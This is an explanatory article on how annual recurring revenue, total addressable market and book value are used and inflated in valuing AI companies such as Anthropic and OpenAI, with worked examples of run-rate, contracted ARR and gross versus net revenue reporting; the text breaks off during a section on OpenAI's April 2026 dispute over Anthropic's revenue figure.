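# Annual recurring revenue, total addressable market and book value in AI company valuations

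## The three numbers and how they enter a price

A company's valuation is an estimate of what the whole company is worth, and it is nearly always the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. People argue about the valuation of an established business using its profits. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are young, can grow several-fold in a year and often report losses, so investors, founders and journalists use other figures. The most common are annual recurring revenue, total addressable market and book value. In 2026 the arguments centered on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed his AI firm xAI that February.

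Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions under contract and active on a given date. It measures the current pace of sales, so a software firm with 1,000 customers, each on a contract of $200 a month, has an ARR of $2.4 million however long it has been selling. AI companies more often publish a looser measure, run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a short recent period multiplied up to a year, with or without contracts behind it. People call both "ARR", and some versions add signed contracts that are not yet in force. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, for instance, used "run rate" and "ARR" for the same July 2026 figure of $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, from a commercial site about shares in private companies, firms usually annualize recent revenue but sometimes annualize recent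 bookings, meaning orders. Accounting rules define neither ARR nor run-rate revenue, but they do govern recognized revenue, which a company records in its accounts as it delivers the service.

Total addressable market (TAM) is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer in its market. If 200,000 dental practices might each pay $3,000 a year for scheduling software, the TAM is $600 million. No company is expected to capture all of it, so TAM is a hypothetical upper limit on future sales. It also depends on how the market is defined. Including doctors and vets would raise the TAM even if the product and its sales stayed the same.

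Book value, also called shareholders' equity, is a company's assets minus its liabilities, as recorded in its accounts. It is roughly the money shareholders have put in, plus the profits the company has kept, minus its losses. A startup that raises $50 million and loses $20 million has a book value of $30 million, however promising its product. The price-to-book ratio is the market value of a company's shares divided by its book value.

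### Cash flows, and why people use shortcuts

In finance theory a company is worth the cash it will pay out to its owners over its whole life, with each payment marked down for the wait and the risk. Take an investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk. To that investor, $100 due in one year is worth $90.91 today, because $90.91 grows to $100 at 10%. The same $100 due in ten years is worth only $38.55. Add up every future payment after this markdown and you have the discounted cash flow value of the company. If the payments grow at a steady rate forever, the long sum shrinks to one line:

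value today = next year's payment ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With a payment of $100 million, a discount rate of 10% and growth of 4%, the company is worth about $1.67 billion. Raising the growth rate to 6% increases that by half, to $2.5 billion, and nobody can reliably forecast a difference of two percentage points in growth decades ahead.

Forecasting is much harder for a company like Anthropic. Its S-1, the prospectus a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, gave outsiders their first detailed look at its finances in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of the year was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. The net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes (loans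 that can turn into shares). The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. Neither the net loss nor the revenue growth leads to a useful forecast, since a forecaster who started from the loss would conclude that the company was worthless, and one who extended the growth for two more years would predict annualized revenue of nearly $6 trillion by the first half of 2028.

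A valuation can also start from the price and work backward to the revenue needed to justify it. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), a slide deck by Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, does this for the $2 trillion valuation then rumored for Anthropic's share sale. Assuming an after-tax operating margin of 30% and a discount rate of 10%, Damodaran finds that Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue if the AI market takes ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. In the ten-year case, a 10% annual return would require the $2 trillion to grow to about $5.2 trillion. Revenue of $1.2 trillion at a 30% margin yields $360 billion of profit, so the company would then have to sell for about fourteen times its profits, which is an ordinary price for a mature firm.

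Most people who quote a valuation skip that calculation and use the three numbers in place of parts of the forecast. ARR is a starting point for future revenue, and TAM is a limit on how far that revenue can grow. Book value is what the owners have invested in the business and not yet lost.

### How a funding round sets a valuation

Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so they have no daily price. Their price is set in a funding round, when the company creates new shares and its managers agree with investors on what to pay for each. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares, including the new ones, gives the post-money valuation. Suppose a firm has 9 million shares and sells 1 million more at $10. It raises $10 million, its post-money valuation is $100 million, and the new investors own a tenth of the firm. Subtracting the new cash gives the pre-money valuation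 of $90 million, which is what the parties thought the firm was worth before the deal.

Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion in its May 2026 round, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round. The pre-money valuation was therefore $900 billion, and the new investors bought about 6.7% of the company. The other 93.3% was valued at the same price per share, which is a rough method because different shares in a private company often carry different rights.

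The announcement also put run-rate revenue at more than $47 billion. Dividing the $965 billion valuation by that figure gives a revenue multiple of about 20.5, so investors paid about $20.50 for each dollar of yearly sales at May's pace.

Is that a lot? The steady-growth formula offers a yardstick, because dividing both sides of it by next year's revenue turns it into a formula for the multiple:

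revenue multiple = share of revenue paid out ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A mature firm that pays out 30% of its revenue and grows 4% a year is worth five times next year's revenue at a discount rate of 10%. No plausible combination of steady growth, payout and discount rate gives a multiple of 20.5. With the same payout and discount rate, revenue would have to grow about 8.5% a year forever, and the company would eventually outgrow the world economy. A multiple of that size makes sense only if revenue grows very fast for some years and then slows, so accepting it means accepting a forecast of that growth, even if nobody has written one down.

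The multiple also lets one split a rise in price into more sales and a higher price per dollar of sales. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), by AllMind, a software vendor that builds partly on Anthropic's models, collects Anthropic's announcements round by round. The multiples for the first two rounds here are calculated by dividing those figures.

| Round | Post-money valuation | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple |
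|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27.1 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |

The valuation rose a little more than fivefold in under nine months, while run-rate revenue rose about ninefold. Investors paid less per dollar of sales each time, so sales growth more than accounts for the rise. The falling price per dollar of sales is roughly what one would expect if some of the growth that earlier investors had paid for had since occurred.

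Comparing multiples can mislead when they use different measures of revenue. AllMind calculates that SpaceX sold its shares in June 2026 at 94.5 times revenue, almost five times Anthropic's multiple of 20.5. But the SpaceX figure uses recognized revenue for all of 2025, while the Anthropic figure uses the pace of sales at a single moment. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, according to Morningstar, and dividing its $965 billion valuation by four times that amount gives a multiple of 51. Cash also affects the multiple, because a buyer of the company gets its bank balance too. Subtracting just the $65 billion of new money from the valuation lowers Anthropic's multiple from 20.5 to about 19.1.

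The valuation, which is the top half of the fraction, also varies with which shares are counted. Anthropic has since gone public on the Nasdaq, so its valuation now changes by the minute with its share price. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), first filed in October, left the price blank, and two weeks later the company gave a range of $70 to $78 a share. At the top of that range, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) put the company at $1.02 trillion, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put it at $1.4 trillion. Parekh's figure is "fully diluted", so it includes shares that do not exist yet but that holders of options and similar rights can claim. At $78 a share, the lower valuation implies about 13 billion shares and the higher one about 18 billion.

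The same gap appeared in news reports of the first trading day, November 19. The shares, sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offering price. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued the company at $1.3 trillion at that close. The 13% fall in the share price is too small to explain the difference, so Constantin and Bhuiyan almost certainly used different share counts.

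### Where each number turns up

ARR and run-rate revenue appear in press releases and funding rounds, where they are often the only figures outsiders have. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026), written when the company filed its draft prospectus in June 2026, compares Anthropic's $47 billion run rate and $965 billion valuation with OpenAI's last valuation of $852 billion, but adds that there were no real numbers yet. A run rate is useful for a company whose sales multiply within months, because last year's accounts describe a much smaller business. However, it leaves out costs and is calculated as if the latest month's revenue will repeat twelve times. Damodaran argues that ARR growth is not enough on its own, and that an 80% rise last year does not come close to justifying Anthropic's shares at any price.

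Total addressable market (TAM) appears in prospectuses and in pitch decks, the slides founders show to investors. In 2026 SpaceX put its TAM at $28.5 trillion (Lichtenberg, *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, 2026). Its 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of that. TAM enters the price through the argument that winning only 1% of the market would bring in $285 billion of revenue, about fifteen times the 2025 figure, but the argument doesn't explain how SpaceX would win that 1%. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), SpaceX cautioned investors not to place undue reliance on statements of future market size. Damodaran accepts that a bigger market makes a business worth more and that any discussion of AI as a business has to start with market size, but calls TAM a "gaming tool" in the hands of founders, venture capitalists and bankers.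 He describes the bankers' estimate of $22 trillion for xAI alone as "more hallucination than estimate".

Companies report book value in audited accounts, and economists have for decades sorted listed shares by price-to-book ratio to see whether the cheap ones earn more afterward. Book value plays very little part in the pricing of AI startups. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, scored Anthropic in June on revenue quality, capital efficiency, governance, independence in computing power and the durability of its advantages, but not on book value. This is mostly because companies must count most research spending as a cost in the year they spend it, so a trained model, which is what investors are paying for, hardly appears among the assets. The assets that do appear are largely cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as showing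 about $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. The remaining cash is less than a seventh of the May valuation.

Book value still matters, partly because one company's funding round can change another company's accounts. Amazon owns preferred stock in Anthropic. AllMind, citing Amazon's quarterly report, notes that Amazon raised the recorded value of that stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to reflect the prices in Anthropic's funding rounds. A price agreed on by a few investors who had seen a run rate thus became part of Amazon's book value and of the figures its shareholders rely on.

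A prospectus must also include a dilution table, which compares the price new buyers pay per share with the net tangible book value (book value without intangible items such as goodwill) behind each share. Suppose a firm with 90 shares and $90 of net tangible assets sells 10 new shares at $20. It now has $290 and 100 shares, or $2.90 a share, so the new buyers' dilution is $17.10. SpaceX's whole offering raised $75 billion, less than $6 for each of its 13 billion shares, and buyers paid $135 a share. SpaceXChart's *S-1 Summary*, from an unofficial site about the stock, says investors do not value SpaceX on book value and the table is there only because the regulator requires it. That fairly describes how people set the price, but the table is still the only place in the prospectus where a buyer can see how much of the price has recorded assets behind it and how much depends on the future.

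Anyone checking a claim about what an AI company is worth can start with the sales figure, since most of the price usually depends on it. The questions to ask are what the figure includes, whether rivals count the same way, what the audited accounts record for the same months, and how much of the revenue is likely to remain a year later. The next step is to rebuild the market size from customers and prices. After that comes the balance sheet, together with the evidence on whether price-to-book ratios have predicted returns. It then helps to know who gains from a flattering figure and which rules constrain them. Comparing all three numbers with a single price is worthwhile only after these checks.

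## How to calculate annual recurring revenue and check what it contains

The strict calculation of annual recurring revenue (ARR) starts from the subscription fees that customers owe for one month:

ARR = monthly subscription fees under contract × 12

A hypothetical startup sells insurers an AI tool for reading claims. Its subscriptions bring in $600,000 a month, so its ARR is 12 times that, or $7.2 million. An insurer that pays $120,000 up front for a year adds $10,000 to the monthly total, regardless of when the cash arrives. The calculation uses the fee each customer pays now. It excludes setup charges because they occur only once, and charges that vary with use because no contract fixes them.

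Stephanie Palazzolo writes in *AI Startups' Revenue Disclosures Get Worse*, a column for The Information, that investors rely on annual recurring revenue when deciding what to pay for shares because it gives them a sense of a startup's size and growth, and some reassurance that its customers will stay. That reassurance depends on the contracts. A customer on a month-to-month plan has promised only one payment, so multiplying it by 12 assumes eleven renewals. The newsletter writer lesbarclays, in *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*, doesn't think this is wrong in itself, but argues that a company annualizing monthly plans should say so.

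ARR also has a history, and four movements change it over a year:

closing ARR = opening ARR + new customers + upgrades − downgrades − cancellations

Suppose the claims startup began the year with ARR of $5.0 million. It won new customers worth $2.4 million, existing customers bought $0.9 million more, others cut back by $0.3 million, and customers worth $0.8 million left. That gives $7.2 million again. A second startup could also go from $5.0 million to $7.2 million by winning $5.2 million of new business and losing $3.0 million. Both would announce the same ARR, but the second has a serious problem with customers leaving.

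The two calculations should agree, so asking for both is an easy first check. A company that can produce the monthly total but not the movements is probably multiplying a revenue figure without tracking the contracts behind it. lesbarclays prefers the version with movements for a similar reason, but the formula in that essay starts from last year's subscription revenue. Opening ARR is a better starting point because a growing company's revenue over a year is well below its annualized rate at year end, so the essay's formula would give too low a figure.

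### Why ARR suited subscription software

ARR became popular with companies that rented out software over the internet from the 2000s on. Garfinkle (2025), in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’*, describes conventions that made it hard to fudge. A customer typically paid by the year for each "seat", or person using the software, and spent more by adding seats. Companies separately tracked the value of signed contracts, the value of active contracts, and the revenue recorded in their accounts. Typically 80% to 90% of the signed value became ARR.

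Traditional business software also has yearly cancellations of around 10% or less, according to lesbarclays, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service) is often 70% or more. If the claims startup matched those figures, its $7.2 million would still be about $6.5 million a year later without any new sales, and around $5 million of the original $7.2 million would be left after delivery costs. Under those conditions, one month's fees are a decent guide to the next year's.

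Many AI companies charge at least partly for use, often by the token or by the task, because each token (a small piece of text) that a language model processes costs the seller money. The customer's bill rises and falls with its workload. An insurer might run ten times as many claims through the tool after a hurricane as in a quiet week, and it has no obligation to run any the next month.

Usage revenue can also be much less profitable. lesbarclays quotes an example by Nikunj Kothari, an investor at FPV Ventures, about a company that sells AI coding software. Its 1,000 customers each pay $20 a month for a seat, or $240,000 a year in total. Together they also spend $200,000 a month on usage, or $2.4 million a year, and the company reports "$2.6M ARR". Kothari describes such companies as buying the underlying model from OpenAI or Anthropic and marking it up by 20%. At that markup, the $2.4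 million of usage leaves a gross profit of $400,000. If the seats earn a 70% margin, they add $168,000, for a total of $568,000. A pure subscription business with the same revenue and a 70% margin would earn a gross profit of about $1.85 million, more than three times as much.

ARR can work for products that include AI, because its usefulness depends far more on what the customer has agreed to pay than on what the software does. Adobe sells its AI features inside ordinary subscriptions, and lesbarclays cites its report of $17.33 billion of ARR from creative and document software in November 2024, up 13% from a year earlier. Verint, which sells customer-service software, reports about $372 million of ARR from AI products, on multi-year contracts with high renewal rates. SoundHound, a voice AI company, is a harder case because its definition of subscription revenue includes usage fees and revenue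 per query.

OpenAI has both subscription and usage revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes the calculation as revenue from active subscriptions in a recent period plus a yearly projection of usage. But *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment when asked how it calculates the figure. So outsiders don't know how much of the $50 billion comes from subscriptions or how long a period the usage projection starts from, and both matter a lot for valuing the company.

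### One startup, four revenue figures

In its best month, the claims startup took in $600,000 of subscription fees, $500,000 of usage fees, $100,000 from paid pilots (short trial projects) and $50,000 of one-off setup fees. It has also signed contracts worth $4.8 million a year with insurers that have not yet started using the tool or paying for it. The table shows which of these amounts each measure includes, in millions of dollars a year.

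| | Strict ARR | Contracted ARR | Run-rate revenue | Run rate plus unstarted contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Usage fees, best month × 12 | – | – | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Paid pilots × 12 | – | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Setup fees × 12 | – | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Signed, not started | – | 4.8 | – | 4.8 |
| Total | 7.2 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 19.8 |
| Valuation at 30 times | $216 million | $360 million | $450 million | $594 million |

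Contracted ARR, usually shortened to CARR and sometimes read as "committed" ARR, is strict ARR plus the yearly value of signed contracts that have not begun:

CARR = ARR + yearly value of signed contracts not yet started

The startup's run-rate revenue is its best month's revenue, $1.25 million, multiplied by 12. Companies often call this "annualized run-rate revenue", which has the same initials as annual recurring revenue, so a press release can call either number "ARR" without stating anything false. The last column has no accepted name, but a founder who wanted the biggest number available could also label it "ARR".

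At 30 times revenue, the startup is worth $216 million using the strict figure and $594 million using the loosest. Usage fees account for $180 million of the $378 million difference, unstarted contracts for $144 million, pilots for $36 million and setup fees for $18 million.

An investor would pay the extra $378 million only by applying the same multiple to both figures. One who knows what is in the $19.8 million can offer 10.9 times that figure and get the same $216 million. Problems arise when an investor takes a multiple from companies that report strict ARR and applies it to one that doesn't, or compares rivals by their headline figures. An identical startup that published only its strict ARR would look a little over a third as big. One investor told the technology news site TechCrunch that once a startup in some category reports CARR as ARR, it is hard for the others not to do the same.

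### Peak months and peak days

The easiest way to raise a run rate is to choose a favorable period to annualize. TechCrunch's May 2026 investigation, *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups*, reports that founders annualize revenue from a quarter, a month, a week or even a day. An investor complained to Garfinkle that founders ten weeks into Y Combinator, a startup training program, think it reasonable to annualize their revenue from week nine.

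A high latest month can reflect growth or a temporary spike. Suppose the claims startup's usage fees over three months were $300,000, $400,000 and $500,000. The last month is a fair measure of the present pace, and may even be too low for next year. If the fees were $350,000, $500,000 and $350,000, a storm probably caused the $500,000 month. Both quarters average $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year, compared with the $6.0 million in the table, which annualizes the $500,000 month. In the second case, using the middle month instead of the quarter would add $36 million to the startup's valuation at 30 times revenue. Annualizing a single day can distort the figure much more. If the tool earned $40,000 in usage fees on the day after a hurricane, that annualizes to $14.6 million, more than the whole company takes in over a year of ordinary months.

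OpenAI's advertising business is the most discussed example of a run rate that isn't recurring revenue. In late August 2026, OpenAI announced that ads in ChatGPT had reached a run rate of $1 billion. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* pointed out that the measure doesn't help much for companies whose sales swing over the year. Advertising sales do, and they don't come from anything resembling a subscription. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI said most campaigns included paying by the click or bidding for particular outcomes, so the revenue from an advertiser ends when it stops buying ads.

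EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave two figures for the ads business at an industry event in early December. The annualized run rate was $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on November 30. The article does not specify how many days of revenue the $3 billion is based on. The claim that OpenAI annualized revenue from Cyber Monday alone comes from a social media post that Maddox (2026) reproduces and builds on in *“ARR” stands for “Fraud”*. This claim is consistent with Friar's reported account but less well supported than the two figures.

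If the claim is right, OpenAI took in about $8.2 million on Cyber Monday, which annualizes to $3 billion, and about $5.5 million on an ordinary day, which annualizes to $2 billion. One day at the higher pace and 364 at the lower would bring in $2.003 billion over a year, so Cyber Monday would have raised the run rate by $1 billion but the year's revenue by less than $3 million. If OpenAI had annualized the whole of November, with 29 ordinary days and one Cyber Monday, the run rate would have been about $2.03 billion.

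Maddox, writing on a personal blog, argues that anyone quoting the $3 billion later that week already had sales data showing that the other days were smaller, and calls the practice fraud. That goes further than the evidence, since EconoTimes reports that Friar also gave the $2 billion figure and linked the rise to the shopping spike. Listeners could therefore discount the larger number, unlike readers who saw only "$3 billion run rate" in a headline. The $2 billion is also impressive on its own, since it is double the August figure after about three months.

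A run rate based on a peak period usually appears in an announcement that doesn't name the period. Asking for monthly revenue for at least the past year, with usage revenue listed separately, makes it hard to mistake a temporary rise caused by a storm or a shopping holiday for growth.

### Pilots and contracts with an exit

Companies often try out AI tools through a pilot, which may last weeks and may cost nothing. Six venture capital investors told Garfinkle that founders count pilots, one-time deals and contracts not yet activated as recurring revenue. One of them described a defense startup that claimed $325,000 of ARR. When the investor asked about the contract, the founder said it was a two-week pilot and that the startup had it "on good authority" that the customer would keep paying. If the founder got to $325,000 by scaling the pilot fee up to a full year, the customer had paid about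 $12,500.

A former employee of a startup that routinely passed off CARR as ARR told TechCrunch that the company had counted at least one substantial pilot, free for a year, at the price the customer would pay afterward. The employee said the board knew about this and knew that the customer could leave before paying the full amount.

The claims startup is paid $100,000 a month for its pilots, which adds $1.2 million to its run rate. How much of that should count depends on how many pilots turn into subscriptions. If four in ten have done so in the past, at a similar price, a fair figure is $480,000. A young company may have no such record, and then nobody knows the right figure. Pilots show up in a customer list as many recent start dates and short terms, so the list is worth requesting, along with the outcome of every pilot that ended in the past year. Founders are less likely to volunteer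 the failures, which matter as much as the successes.

Exit clauses cause a similar problem in contracts that look annual. An investor gave Garfinkle the example of a startup that books a $1 million annual contract that the customer can cancel after three months without giving a reason, so the customer has committed to only $250,000. Traditional software contracts usually carried a heavy fee for leaving early, which discouraged cancellation and recovered some of the lost revenue. In a second column, *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses*, Palazzolo of The Information reports that investors heard pitches from AI startups with impressive growth and learned only in due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before signing, that customers could leave at any time for free.

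Many companies' accounts include a figure that helps check ARR, called "remaining performance obligations", which is the amount customers have contracted for that the company has not yet earned. C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, discloses it, according to lesbarclays. The claims startup has $7.2 million of active subscriptions. If customers signed one-year contracts at an even pace through the year, the average contract has about six months left, and the obligations on those subscriptions should be around $3.6 million. If they are only $600,000, customers have committed to about one month. Accounting rules generally exclude periods that a customer can cancel without a real penalty, so a weak contract lowers this figure but not ARR. A private company may not calculate the figure, in which case the alternative is to read the termination clauses in the contracts of the ten or so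 largest customers and ask what share of ARR could be cancelled within 90 days.

### Credits, discounts and one-off fees

Prepaid credits can distort annual recurring revenue in a way that is harder to spot, because the customer has paid real money. AI companies often sell usage in advance as credits, which the customer uses up over time. Suppose one insurer bought a year's supply of credits from the claims startup for $120,000, and the startup counted the whole purchase as usage revenue in its best month. Multiplied by 12, that sale becomes $1.44 million of the $6.0 million usage line, though the customer spends $120,000 a year. The accounts would record about $10,000 a month as the insurer used the credits. Free credits are worse, because a startup that values them at list price is reporting revenue nobody pays. Both practices tend to push the run rate well above twelve times the month's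 recognized revenue. An analyst can correct for them by asking for usage revenue as customers consumed it, minus anything given away.

Discounts can inflate ARR when a startup counts the future price instead of the current one. A startup may offer a three-year contract that costs $100,000 in the first year and $300,000 in the third. The customer pays $100,000 now, so strict ARR is $100,000. lesbarclays describes AI startups that report the third-year figure as today's ARR, even where the customer can cancel well before the third year begins. A startup that did this with every contract could triple its reported ARR without billing any more. Its founders could do this in good faith if they believed that customers would stay, but a customer who signed up at a third of the price has not yet shown that it will pay the full amount.

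Someone with access to invoices can catch this in minutes by spreading any annual payments over their term, multiplying last month's subscription billing by 12, and comparing the result with the claimed ARR. Someone without invoices can ask whether the figure uses current prices or final ones. It should use current prices.

Consulting and setup fees are the clearest example of revenue that doesn't recur, but Palazzolo reports that some AI startups include consulting fees in ARR. Counting $50,000 of setup fees in one month as $600,000 of ARR assumes that the claims startup will sign up and install the same number of new insurers every month. It may well do that, and the fees are legitimate revenue, but they depend on future sales and the startup has to pay staff to do the work. Public companies often report subscriptions and professional services separately, as C3.ai does, and an investor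 can ask a private company for the same split.

### Contracts that have not started

The most public dispute has been about CARR. On April 17, 2026, Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal AI startup Spellbook, posted on X that many AI startups were setting revenue records with a dishonest metric, that the biggest venture funds supported the practice, and that it misled journalists. He called it a "huge scam". The post got more than 200 reshares and comments.

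TechCrunch then spoke to more than a dozen founders, investors and startup finance professionals, and found mainly that startups commonly report CARR publicly as ARR, in many cases with their investors' knowledge. One venture capitalist had seen companies whose CARR was 70% higher than their ARR, although much of the extra would never turn into revenue. Several investors said they knew directly of at least one prominent startup that had announced more than $100 million of ARR when only a fraction came from paying customers. The rest came from contracts the startup had not yet implemented.

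TechCrunch's 70% gap is serious: a $100 million headline would contain about $59 million of real ARR, because $59 million plus 70% is $100 million. The claims startup has a similar gap, with CARR of $12 million, 67% above its ARR. A personal blog post, *The Letter VCs Are Quietly Deleting from ARR*, puts headline figures at three to five times real ARR in some confirmed cases, which would leave between $20 million and $33 million under a $100 million headline. It would be unwise to rely on that range, because it has a weaker source than the 70% gap and the same post miscalculates TechCrunch's figure as $30 million of real ARR under a $100 million headline.

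TechCrunch's investigation shows that the practice exists and is familiar to insiders, but not how many startups do it, because many of its sources were anonymous and people with a story to tell were probably more willing to talk. Three of the four founders it quotes by name as critics run legal technology companies, so the practice may be more common in that market, or founders there may be more bothered by it. These founders also compete for customers and staff with rivals that inflate their figures, which gives them an interest in criticizing the practice. They may still be right, and investors with less reason to complain also confirmed it. *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) reported in late October that founders and investors still questioned whether companies separated active business from contracts that had produced no sales.

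CARR is useful when a product takes a long time to install. Installing an AI system in a hospital or an energy company can take many months after the signature, and a supplier that reported only strict ARR would look as if it had stopped selling. Bessemer Venture Partners, an investment firm, set out the calculation in 2021 and said the company should subtract the customers it expects to lose and the reductions it expects others to make, a step startups often omit. Garfinkle describes 80% to 90% of unstarted contracts going live at older software companies. At that rate, the claims startup's unstarted contracts are worth $3.8 million to $4.3 million, and its CARR falls from $12 million to about $11.0 million to $11.5 million. If only half go live, CARR is $9.6 million. lesbarclays would allow the measure mainly for established companies, and for contracts due to start in the next month or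 quarter.

Contracts that have not started show up as a gap between the customers a company announces and the customers who use the product. The most useful document is a schedule of signed contracts with their start dates, along with last year's schedule marked to show which contracts began on time, late or never. If most of the earlier contracts went live, there is some reason to expect that the current ones will too.

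### When a looser figure is fair

Run-rate revenue is easiest to defend when a company is growing fast. If a company's revenue has grown 10% a month for a year and reached $1 million in the latest month, its revenue over the past twelve months is $7.5 million and its run rate is $12 million. If the growth continues, it will earn $23.5 million over the next twelve months. The run rate is what it would earn over those months if growth stopped today and no customers left, so it can be a cautious estimate for a business like this.

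Run rate is no longer a cautious estimate if customers leave. If growth stops and the company loses 5% of its revenue each month, it will earn $8.7 million over the next year, not the $12 million run rate. The defense of run rate therefore works for companies that are still adding customers quickly or that keep the ones they have, but the figure alone doesn't show which companies those are. lesbarclays, who is scathing about inflated ARR, still recommends run-rate or recognized revenue over ARR for businesses that mainly sell AI products, and calls run rate decent back-of-the-napkin math. Part of the reason is that calling the same number "ARR" makes a claim about contracts that "run-rate revenue" does not.

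The other defense is that investors know the real figure. An employee at one startup told TechCrunch that the company claimed $50 million of ARR in its marketing when the actual figure was $42 million, and that its investors had access to books showing the lower amount. Some founders and investors treat a gap like that as negligible because they expect growth to close it soon. At 10% monthly growth, $42 million would pass $50 million in under two months.

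This is persuasive about investors who asked to see the books and knew what to look for, but it doesn't help anyone else who acts on the number. A job candidate weighing shares in the company against a safer salary sees the $50 million, and so does a customer deciding which supplier will still be around in three years. A rival's investors may use it to judge whether their own company is falling behind. Sometimes outsiders have only the company's claim. In the summer of 2025 Cluely, a startup that advertised its AI assistant as a way to "cheat on everything", said it had doubled its ARR to $7 million in a week. Two investors mentioned this to Garfinkle as an example of the announcements then going around. Under the strict definition, Cluely would have had to add about $290,000 a month of subscription fees in seven days. A few large contracts or a rush of monthly subscribers could do that,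 but the two would have very different chances of lasting the year. An outsider would need the list of new contracts, with their terms and start dates, to tell which it was.

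## How to compare run-rate revenue between companies and with audited accounts

Outsiders have little to check a startup's run rate against, but the biggest AI companies have rivals of similar size and, in Anthropic's case, published accounts. In early September 2026, journalists were comparing Anthropic's run rate of over $65 billion with OpenAI's, which OpenAI said was on track to exceed $40 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that both firms annualize recent sales in roughly similar ways but differ mainly in how they count sales made through cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet.

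### One sale, two revenue figures

Suppose an insurer pays a cloud provider $100 for access to an AI model. The provider keeps $20 and passes $80 to the AI company. Under gross reporting, the AI company records revenue of $100 and lists the provider's $20 as a cost. Under net reporting, it records revenue of $80, and the $20 does not appear in its accounts.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
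| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Computing cost | $50 | $50 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 37.5% |
| Provider's share, recorded as a selling cost | $20 | none |
| Profit on the sale | $30 | $30 |
| Value at 20 times revenue | $2,000 | $1,600 |

The AI company keeps the same $30 either way. But if the insurer spends $100 every year, an investor who pays 20 times revenue values the customer at $400 more under gross reporting. Gross reporting also gives a higher gross margin, because gross margin leaves out selling costs. Patience (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, that Anthropic puts the cloud providers' share under sales and marketing, so its accounts follow the left-hand column.

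The gap between the columns depends on how much the provider keeps. If it kept $80 of the $100 and passed on $20, gross revenue would be five times net revenue. Patience says OpenAI counts about 20 cents of each dollar customers spend through cloud partners. Switching between gross and net reporting would therefore change OpenAI's revenue far more than Anthropic's for the same amount of partner sales.

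### Who controls the service

Under US accounting rules, the choice depends on who controls the service just before the customer gets it. If the AI company does, it is the "principal", the cloud provider is an "agent" earning a commission, and the AI company records the full $100. If the cloud provider does, it is the principal and the AI company records only what it receives. Accountants look at who is responsible if the service fails, who sets the price, and who loses money if capacity bought in advance goes unused. A supermarket that buys bread and throws away what it can't sell records the full price of each loaf it sells, while a website that books hotel rooms for a commission normally records only the commission.

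Cloud sales of AI models fall between the supermarket and the website. The cloud company has the customer's account and sends the bill, but the AI company built the model and keeps improving it. Anthropic considers itself the main provider and treats the cloud companies as distribution channels. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider for sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Patience considers both positions defensible.

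So neither company is necessarily cheating. A firm has to judge which method to use, and it knows which one gives the bigger number, but it can't switch each quarter to the one that makes it look best, because its auditor and the regulator can ask for its reasons.

### The April dispute over Anthropic's figure

In an internal memo that journalists obtained in April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's run rate "inflated" and accused the company of using accounting methods to make its "revenue look bigger than it is" (Axios, *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*, 2026). According to Gizmodo, Dresser put the excess at about $8 billion and objected to "grossing up" the revenue that Anthropic shares with Google and Amazon. Her adjustment would lower Anthropic's run rate from $30 billion to $22 billion, below OpenAI's reported $24 billion.

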